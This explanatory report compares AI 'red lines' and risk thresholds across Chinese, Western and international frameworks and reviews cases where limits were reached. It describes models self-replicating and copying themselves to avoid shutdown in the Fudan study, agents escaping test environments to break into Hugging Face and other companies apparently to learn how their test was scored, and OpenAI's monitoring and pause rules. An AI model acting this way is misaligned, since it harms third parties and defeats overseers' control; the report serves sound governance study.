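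That is sensible for a single release, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a line that must not be crossed. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than the one before, every release can look harmless, yet after ten releases the danger is about 2.6 times the original level. Tse and colleagues recognize this problem and ask developers to periodically review whether the trend across releases calls for a different threshold. They don't propose a cap on the total danger, which would stop this gradual increase.

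The threshold also depends on societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. Tse and colleagues add this to the three dimensions of version 1.0. A model crosses the threshold when environment, threat source and capability together "outpace" what society can absorb. For example, the same biology model might move from the red zone to the yellow zone if every company that makes DNA to order screened its orders for dangerous sequences. Open models can also raise resilience, because defenders can adapt them and run them on their own computers.

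Any estimate of risk should include resilience, but Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society at the time of release", and an open-weight model has no single receiving society. People can download it in countries with good biosecurity and in countries with almost none, and a pathogen released in one country can spread to others. Resilience can also decline after the weights are released. A cautious developer would have to base the threshold on the least resilient society the model could plausibly harm, which would make it much lower than one based on conditions in China or the United States.

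Because release can't be undone, the zones also mean something different for open-weight models. A closed model in the yellow zone can go on sale with better safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model must at first withhold full release, so the yellow line already imposes a temporary prohibition. In the meantime, the developer can offer the model through its own servers, give vetted researchers access or open it up in steps, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. If a developer discovers only after release that a model belongs in the red zone, it can no longer suspend the model, and Tse and colleagues can only shift the response to the platforms and companies that host copies. These hosts have limited reach, because restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

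Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their risk analysis because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. In the meantime, a model that crosses version 2.0's red line for loss of control would still have its release suspended. One reason not to wait for the evidence is that the first IDAIS statement demanded the shutdown of a dangerous system and all its copies, which is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

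### The yellow line as a capability threshold

Judged by the four questions for comparing limits, the Shanghai framework's yellow line works like a capability threshold in Western frameworks, with one difference. The yellow line applies to a threat scenario, which testers check mainly through the model's capabilities. Crossing it leads to stronger safeguards, and a model with those safeguards may go ahead. The difference is that a yellow line should come early enough to leave some room before the danger is severe.

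*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the Western forum LessWrong, proposes nearly the same design as the Shanghai framework, including its attention to bottlenecks. The post starts from a case in which Anthropic added protections for a biological threshold that it judged its model had not reached. It recommends that companies keep their existing thresholds "as red lines" and put warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes bottlenecks. Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose.

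The red line is harder to match with a Western equivalent because it applies to an outcome, while most Western companies start their written limits from what a model can do. Meta is the main exception and a near counterpart, though not a strong one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Meta had the only outcome-based thresholds among the companies assessed, but the reviewers thought its trigger for safeguards was set too high and that it was unclear who made the decisions.

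Under the Shanghai framework, a limit rises and falls with society's resilience, a rule with no real counterpart among the Western companies' thresholds. OpenAI's 2021 baseline, for example, stays the same however well society prepares. A fixed baseline is easier to check and harder to argue away. The Chinese rule tracks the actual danger more closely, but a developer that wants to release a model can always be optimistic about how much society can absorb.

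The Shanghai framework differs from both the Western policies and the scientists' red lines in who sets and enforces the limits. Anthropic and OpenAI write limits for themselves. A research institute and a social enterprise wrote the Shanghai framework's limits for a whole industry, so a developer that adopted them would not be choosing its own red lines. The developer would still run the tests and assign the zone, and no outside body could overrule it. The Beijing scientists had wanted developers to prove their case to a regulator, but the framework keeps the term "red line" without including that regulator.

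Safeguards can make it permissible to proceed at both lines. At the yellow line this requires stronger protection, and at the red line safeguards can end a suspension. They mostly cannot do this for open-weight models, because so few safeguards still work once the weights are published. The closest thing to an absolute red line in these texts therefore depends less on the term "red line" than on the fact that a release cannot be undone.

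### Who has adopted the frameworks?

All versions of the framework are voluntary, and few developers have publicly adopted them. The laboratory applies the lines in its own tests of other companies' models. Among commercial developers, Z.AI is the clearest case of adoption. It co-wrote the framework for open-weight models, which uses the GLM-5.3 release to illustrate its approach. The Future of Life Institute noted that Z.AI had also begun to disclose more about how it assesses risks by late 2025. Zhou's page at Tsinghua University describes *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but names none of them.

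Other Chinese companies have signed the industry's general safety commitments, which don't require them to adopt red or yellow lines. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. METR's list of the twelve developers that had published frontier safety policies included two from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none from mainland China.

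*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, most of whose authors are at Chinese universities, proposes to close this gap by law. Chinese regulators would require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to maintain policies with capability thresholds and planned safeguards. This would fit existing institutions, because Chinese emergency law already divides disaster management into four phases, and thresholds and tests belong to the first two, prevention and early warning. The paper also points out that regulators already set numerical pass marks for chatbots' content, so a numerical limit on dangerous capabilities would not be a new kind of rule.

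The Chinese government may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) of open-weight models to balance their benefits against their security risks, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Under such a system, the state could decide which models' weights may be published, a decision that Tse and colleagues leave to the developer.

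## Which terms do international agreements use?

Governments and companies have signed several international texts that limit dangerous AI, but few use the term "red line". Most refer to thresholds or prohibitions. Campaigners and journalists often call these limits red lines, so it helps to check each text's wording and what it requires of signatories.

### "Intolerable" risk at the Seoul summit

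On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates among their home countries. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, reports that each company agreed to publish a safety framework that sets out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish the details.

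The words "unless mitigated" make the promise conditional, even though "intolerable" sounds like a red line. Good safeguards make an otherwise intolerable model acceptable. The official text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also lets each company base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. One company can therefore set a capability threshold and another a risk threshold, and both keep the promise. Companies should seek input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but they make the final choice.

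AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the commitments as a private-sector proposal that is not in force as law.

Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. Four more companies joined later, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. None of the three Chinese companies was on METR's list of published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Outsiders cannot tell whether a signatory has exceeded its thresholds until it publishes them.

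On the second day of the summit, ministers signed a text of their own. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented it as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. These would mark when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without appropriate mitigations. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* gives two possible examples: evading human oversight and helping somebody create weapons of mass destruction. Both are close to red lines that scientists had proposed in Beijing two months earlier.

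The ministers had not yet set a threshold, so they promised only to work on proposals over the following months. The main declaration of the later Paris summit contained no thresholds.

China signed the declaration of the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) did not include China in the list of ministers at the top. It is the only one of the three summit texts from Bletchley to Paris that promised shared thresholds. China signed the Paris text, but the United States did not, so the Bletchley declaration is the only one of the three that both of the world's leading AI powers signed.

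Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, calls the ministers' thresholds "red lines". The article itself correctly describes them as points at which risk would be unacceptable "without safeguards in place". Someone who read only the headline could have thought that 27 governments were planning a ban.

### Prohibitions and risk tiers in the European Union

The EU has gone furthest in turning limits on AI into law, and it treats uses and models differently.

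As adopted in 2024, Article 5 of the AI Act bans eight practices, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse for it) and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The bans have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act calls these "prohibited AI practices", but most people would call them red lines, because a company can't make social scoring legal by adding safeguards. Some of the bans have exceptions. Police may not normally use live facial recognition in public places, but a court or similar authority can allow it to find a missing person or prevent an imminent terrorist attack.

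The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it does not ban any capability. The Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how developers can do this and names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable "systemic risk tiers", mainly in terms of what a model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it or else withhold or withdraw the model.

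Both texts cover manipulation, but they treat it differently. A company breaks the law if its shopping app manipulates people into ruinous purchases, however good its risk management is. Training a model able to manipulate millions of people is not banned, but the company must measure that ability against tiers it defined itself, add safeguards and satisfy the regulator that the remaining risk is acceptable.

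Signing the Code is voluntary, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Companies that do not sign must still manage systemic risk and show in some other way that they comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover if they do not comply. This gives the Code more force than the Seoul commitments, although companies write their own thresholds under both.

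An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, treats both the Act and the Code as examples of red lines. That description fits the Act's bans well, but the Code is structured like a company's safety framework.

The same article lists four multilateral texts as red lines. One is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, although the ministers' thresholds allow for mitigation. Another is the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which calls on organisations not to develop or deploy AI systems that facilitate terrorism, among other harms. A third is UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all of UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted. The recommendation states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. This is an absolute limit on a use of AI, and the Chinese government accepted it in a non-binding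 document.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the last of the four, requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. The article describes the convention as including a moratorium, but a government could make the assessment, decide against a ban and still comply. The convention is a treaty and legally binds the states that ratify it, but this provision only requires them to consider a red line.

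### "Red lines" and "risk thresholds" in the Singapore Consensus

Scientists have distinguished the terms less carefully than lawyers have. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), lists "developing technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" as a task for future work, as if the two were alternatives. Elsewhere it describes thresholds as "useful markers for further intervention", whereas a red line is a limit that nobody may cross.

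The red lines campaign later cited the consensus as support in the OECD article. The citation is fair, but the support is limited because the phrase comes from a list of open research problems. The contributors agreed that somebody should work out how to define such limits, but not on any particular limit or on whether crossing one should lead to a ban.

The more useful idea in the 2025 text is that rival AI developers could cooperate on carefully defined risk thresholds, much as Airbus and Boeing cooperate on safety. The two companies compete for every order but share safety information because a crash harms confidence in flying generally. Similarly, a developer gives away little by explaining how much help with hacking it considers too much, and everyone gains if its competitors adopt a sensible limit too.

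By the second meeting, in May 2026, the steering committee included Andrew Yao, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) revises the sentence about "useful markers", so that thresholds now "serve as early warnings or red lines". The same kind of measurement can therefore mark two different points, much as in the Shanghai laboratory's framework. The text does not show whether Zhou, the laboratory's director, influenced the new wording.

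The 2026 edition also uses the two terms for different dangers. For biological and chemical weapons, the contributors want "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" and studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. For loss of control, they want "clear, operationalizable red lines". One explanation is that help with weapons comes in degrees. Textbooks and search engines already provide some, so the question is how much more is too much. Losing control of an AI system looks more like something that either happens or doesn't. But the contributors expect that people might also lose control gradually, as AI systems gain economic and political influence. A red line against that would need some measure of how much influence is too much.

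The contributors state that the consensus is "not a policy document", and it is not binding. It suggests that future obligations could be checked through mechanisms built into computer hardware, which would let a company or state prove it was complying without revealing its secrets.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members include two from China, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 and will produce a full report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

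The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) observes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. But the developers define these thresholds "without standardized evaluation or external verification", which the panel considers a weakness. Companies also largely design the tests, and governments mostly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel compares this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess.

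The panel stops short of calling for shared thresholds. It writes that rapid international action on "shared standards" could prevent a race to the bottom, but it does not specify whether those standards should include limits on risk. It also does not use the term "red line", although its leaders, Bengio and Ressa, both support the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can describe a gap in the rules more easily than it can propose a rule to fill it. The mandate also excludes military AI, the subject of some of the most widely supported red lines.

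The panel recommends that evaluators assess a whole system, including its tools, users and surroundings, and not just the model. A threshold based on such an assessment would be closer to a risk threshold, or to China's grading of AI applications, than to the capability thresholds of most Western companies.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Ressa announced the Global Call on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. By then, more than 200 prominent people and more than 50 organisations had signed it. They urged governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with ways to enforce it.

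The call is the clearest demand for red lines in any of these texts, but it also relies on thresholds. The signatories want the red lines to build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that all providers of advanced AI are accountable to "shared thresholds". Much like the UN panel, they object that each company has its own limits, and they want common ones that no company can rewrite. They leave governments to decide where the lines should be.

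Supporters of the campaign explain in the OECD article how this could work. Policymakers would first draw two boundaries for each red line, one around definitely acceptable behaviour and one around definitely unacceptable behaviour. Experts would then study cases to narrow the grey area between them. After that, developers would have to prove that their systems stay on the acceptable side of the line before releasing them.

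The article applies this to the Beijing scientists' red line against power seeking, and suggests banning any action that gives an AI system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This wording is easier to test than "unduly increase its power", but it covers too much. A coding agent that installs a better search tool has substantially increased its capability to achieve goals, and nobody objects to that. "Substantially" is also a matter of degree, which the red line was supposed to avoid.

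Proving that a model will stay within a red line is harder still. The campaigners ask whether developers can do this for today's language models, and answer "probably they cannot". Nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough, and people keep finding ways round the safeguards. The campaigners think developers should then have to build AI differently, just as a company that can't show its nuclear plant is safe may not run it. If enforced, this rule would keep most of today's leading models off the market. That may be right if the danger is great enough, but it helps explain why governments have been reluctant to sign.

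The comparison with nuclear power also shows where a threshold enters the argument. Regulators do not require proof that a reactor will never melt down. They require proof that the probability is extremely low. To take an invented case, suppose people ask a chatbot for help with biological weapons 1,000 times a day, and its refusals fail once in every 1,000 attempts. It crosses the red line about once a day. If society could accept one failure in ten years, the refusals could fail only once in about 3.65 million attempts. So a red line specifies what must not happen, and a developer still needs a risk threshold to know how certain it must be. (Real failures are also less evenly spread. An attacker who finds a trick that works can use it again and tell others.)

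### From New York to Athens, by way of London

The United States rejected this approach two days after the launch. At a Security Council debate on AI, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the country rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China's representative was more receptive and said that AI had to stay under human control. Like Li Qiang's remark in Davos, this did not commit China to a particular limit.

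In December 2025 The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the call, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in private at the Athens Roundtable, held that year in London. Some worked for AI companies or government safety institutes. The Future Society's summary, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, describes the goal as "measurable and enforceable red line thresholds", which combines the two terms.

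Participants discussed red lines in seven areas, from weapons to children's safety. The proposals apply to almost everything a limit can apply to:

- Courts should not let AI decide criminal sentences, which is a limit on use.
- AI systems should never encourage suicide, which is a limit on behaviour.
- Developers should not release models with "superhuman persuasion" abilities, which is a limit on capability.

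Participants discussed an outright ban on AI systems that update their own weights as they learn, although this kind of learning also has harmless uses. They recognised that AI already helps to improve AI, and that any limit on how much it may do so would look arbitrary.

Participants also considered a measure for that danger that was much closer to an if-then commitment. Reaching certain capability milestones, which are "yet to be defined", would trigger tighter restrictions and might stop development entirely before anyone lost control. Participants also suggested that regulators could start by holding companies to the limits in their own frameworks, which the summary calls "internal red lines or limits". By that description, Anthropic's and OpenAI's capability thresholds are already red lines, but no one enforces them.

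The organisers had campaigned for red lines, and their sympathetic guests made many proposals. But even these experts did not expect a treaty soon. They broadly agreed that it would be more practical to put red lines into procurement rules, loan conditions and industry-specific regulations, and to write model laws that countries could adapt. Several wanted to rely on existing treaties.

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which include China and the United States, undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop biological weapons. The two countries have made no commitment that absolute to each other in any AI text. But the convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Many in the Athens group feared a similar failure with AI and warned that red lines would be purely symbolic without technical means of verification.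 One proposal was for governments to set acceptable levels of risk and license independent organisations to check that companies meet them. A company that failed could lose its licence to operate.

As of early December 2026, governments have not reached the kind of agreement the Global Call demanded. The last opportunity on the Athens list is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The host, the United States, rejected global AI governance in 2025, so the deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

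### The United States and China

Athens participants thought any universal red line on loss of control would require the United States and China to coordinate first. The two countries showed in their November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons that they can agree on a narrow limit.

Agreement on frontier AI is harder because each government also wants its own companies to win. At talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) as a standard technique, Reuters reported that November. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. The dispute is about who gets to have advanced models, and settling it would not limit what the models may do.

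Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, though he opposes a general pause. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out his plan for legislation. It would require frontier developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

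This is structured as a set of thresholds, since work can continue once a developer has met the conditions or the waiting period has ended. Only the government's power to block training could work as a prohibition. The main change from Anthropic's own policy is that the state would make the final decision.

A waiting period could also let foreign competitors catch up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. One wait of 60 to 90 days would close most of a 3-month gap, or a quarter or less of a 12-month gap. Several waits in a row could close the gap entirely unless Chinese developers also waited. American legislation can't require that of them, so this kind of pacing would eventually need an agreement with Beijing, or at least a reason to believe that Chinese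 developers face similar limits.

### The texts compared

| Text | Date | Term for the limit | What the limit applies to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | November 2021 | Uses that "should not" happen | Uses | None |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | Thresholds for "intolerable" risk | Capability or risk, as each company chooses | Voluntary |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Thresholds for "severe" risk | Risk from a model's capabilities | Political promise to develop thresholds |
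| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | "Moratorium or ban" | Uses | Treaty duty to assess the need for one |
| US-China nuclear statement | November 2024 | Human control | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Political |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force for these bans since February 2025 | Prohibited practices | Uses | Binding, with fines |
| Singapore Consensus, first edition | 2025 | "Red lines" or risk thresholds | Left to future research | None |
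| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Systemic risk tiers | Mainly capabilities | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | Red lines and "shared thresholds" | Uses and behaviours | None |
| Athens Roundtable | December 2025 | "Red line thresholds" | Uses, behaviours and capabilities | None |
| UN panel's preliminary report | July 2026 | Companies' "risk thresholds" | Describes existing limits and sets none | None |
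| Singapore Consensus, second edition | July 2026 | Thresholds as "early warnings or red lines" | Risk, capabilities and behaviour | None |
| Amodei's plan | November 2026 | Conditions and a waiting period | Training, and the use of new models to build others | Proposal |

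## What happened when a red line or threshold was reached?

Since December 2024, researchers and companies have announced several times that an AI model had reached, or might have reached, a red line or threshold. Some announcements led to delays and new safeguards within days, while others changed nothing for the model concerned.

### The Fudan study of self-replication

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and three colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published a paper titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. Nine months earlier, the scientists in Beijing had proposed a red line against systems able to copy themselves without human approval and assistance.

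Pan and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. A language model only produces text, so they connected each model to software that let it make plans, run commands on a computer and read the results. They told each model to copy itself and left it to work. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the models tried to work around the problem, sometimes by killing other programs or restarting the machine. In further experiments, the models copied themselves to avoid a shutdown and made copies that made more copies.

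Ten trials can't give a precise success rate, but a single success is enough to cross a line that forbids an ability. A more serious objection is that the test was easy. The models' files were already on the computer, the researchers supplied the hardware, and nobody tried to stop the copying. Under those conditions, self-replication mostly means copying files and starting a program, which system administrators do every day. The danger people have in mind is a model that escapes its developer's computers, finds machines elsewhere and keeps running despite attempts to remove it.

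The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the separate skills that self-replication would need. In late 2025, the five best models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep their access. The weaker Fudan models had succeeded at the copying stage a year earlier because their test made it much easier. AISI adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try.

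The Fudan result still fits the wording of the Beijing red line, which does not specify how difficult the copying has to be. The experimenters approved the copying by asking for it but did not assist, so on a strict reading both models crossed the line. The study therefore showed that the red line lacked a test to distinguish a worrying copy from a trivial one.

Neither Meta nor Alibaba withdrew its model after the finding, and a withdrawal would have achieved little because the weights were already public. The Fudan group later tested 32 AI systems and reported in March 2025 that 11 could copy themselves. By then, Anthropic had stopped treating the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

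### Green and yellow results in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's first tests under its own framework ended on 10 July 2025. They covered 18 models, including the two from the Fudan study. The laboratory placed every model in the green or yellow zone and none in the red.

The second round, in February 2026, covered 13 newer models. The two editions of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* give these results:

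| Risk area | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green | Models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Reasoning models were much more persuasive than the previous generation |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most | No new tests |
| Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Training data with only 1–5% flawed examples was enough to make models dishonest in other areas |
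| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | Agents picked up unsafe habits, and reminders about safety gave only superficial protection |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New test under repeated threats of termination |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned | No new tests |

In 2025, the only models outside the green zone for self-replication were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Neither Fudan model is a reasoning model, so by the laboratory's count, two models that had supposedly passed a red line in December had not reached even a yellow line by July. The laboratory used a stricter definition of self-replication, which requires an agent to set up a working copy of itself on other machines without supervision. Whether a model has crossed the line can therefore depend entirely on the definition testers choose.

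The yellow results had no direct consequences either. The framework prescribes controlled deployment for a yellow model, but other organisations had already developed and released these models. Thirteen of the 18 were open-weight. The laboratory also noticed that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling among newer models, and it called for collective action.

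The absence of red results is less reassuring than it sounds. For instance, the laboratory tested Claude Sonnet 4 but not the stronger Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May with extra protections against biological misuse.

The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* dropped the column of zones from its overview table, which makes it hard to see whether the newer models had moved closer to a line. It gave more space to remedies, including a training method that made models up to 62% less susceptible to persuasion. The framework does not require developers to adopt such methods.

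### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai framework, also tracks other companies' models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform calculates a risk index from each model's dangerous capabilities and its performance on safety tests. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the platform's first report. Over the previous year, the highest index reached by any model had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell, which suggests that developers can bring the risk back down.

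By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. On 12 August, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026), reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a "key threshold".

A severalfold rise is far larger than the earlier increases. But Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and a change in how an index is calculated can raise or lower it even when the models stay the same. The new figures are therefore better for comparing models with one another than for measuring how much the danger has grown since 2025.

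Concordia AI's Brian Tse had asked ministers in Seoul for both early warnings and responses to them. The monitor provides the warnings, but Concordia AI cannot require developers to act when their models cross the threshold.

### Biological safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it acted on its own test results by activating its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. In one of its trials, people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%.

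Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, though it did not conclude that the model had. It therefore released the model with biological classifiers and better protection of the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, stayed at level 2.

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out how it would strengthen its safeguards and testing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it put the High safeguards in place as a precaution.

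AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports that several major developers introduced new precautionary safeguards in 2025. A second update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled that year.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory reached nearly the same finding about biology within a few weeks of each other. None could rule out that a model had reached a limit. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards before release, while the laboratory recommended more detailed study. The companies were testing their own models and had promised in advance what they would do, whereas the laboratory was testing other developers' models after release.

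The added safeguards did not always work as intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, mentions a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company did not notice for eleven months. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic had activated its safeguards could not have discovered the gap.

### Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3

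The closest Chinese counterpart is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Z.AI was concerned that the model's abilities could serve attackers as well as defenders. It first gave the model to vetted security partners, who evaluated it in controlled settings, and then opened access more widely, including through its own servers. According to Tse and colleagues, it published the full weights only when the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete.

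The framework for open-weight models prescribes a staged release for the yellow zone. But Z.AI and Concordia AI published that framework in November, three months after the release, and they describe GLM-5.3 as an illustration of staged access, not as a model that had crossed a particular line. The case is therefore good evidence that a Chinese developer will hold back a model's weights over safety concerns, but weaker evidence that a yellow line caused the delay.

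### The break-ins of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered its production systems and taken internal datasets. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how their cybersecurity test was scored. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

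Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found the cases by checking its test records, and later added a fourth. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. The newsletter Last Week in AI reports that models from Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reached the internet during tests that summer. At three of the four companies, the models attacked other companies' systems.

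The Beijing line on cyberattacks has two parts, autonomy and serious damage. No person chose the targets in these incidents, so the attacks were autonomous. The damage is more debatable, since the models were not trying to cause losses. But the line concerns what a system can do, and a model that can get into a company's production systems by itself could presumably do expensive damage there. On the most natural reading, some of these models had crossed the line. The scientists' first statement would have required the companies to shut down those models and all their copies, but none of the companies did so.

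The companies' own thresholds did not capture the incidents well either. OpenAI had not classed any of the models that attacked Hugging Face as Critical, its strictest level for cybersecurity. Astra, the first model it placed at that level, took no part in the attack. Anthropic had no threshold for offensive hacking, which is not among the four threats its policy covers, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, although the commentary also found that offensive hacking accounted for more of the changes in the company's risk report than anything else.

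The tests also created some of the danger, because the models ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic describes this as standard for cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. To find out whether a model has crossed a limit on capability, testers therefore have to run it when it is more likely to violate a limit on behaviour. That requires a secure test environment, which these tests did not have.

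In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also began to monitor many more training runs and tests. In August, it estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. If the monitoring raises a serious alarm and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

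Public authorities responded too. A member of Congress introduced a bill, and 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. In November, according to the Los Angeles Times, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These were reactions to an actual break-in and did not depend on whether a model had reached a red line or threshold.

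### Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

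OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules and continued the rest. It restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, after experts saw it break through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

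OpenAI's framework prescribes a halt at Critical. OpenAI also requires safeguards to work during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It had already spent weeks adding safeguards when it formally classified Astra as Critical, so the classification did not stop anything. Its earlier admission that it could not rule out Critical had more practical effect because it led to the partial pause, just as uncertainty had led Anthropic to activate ASL-3.

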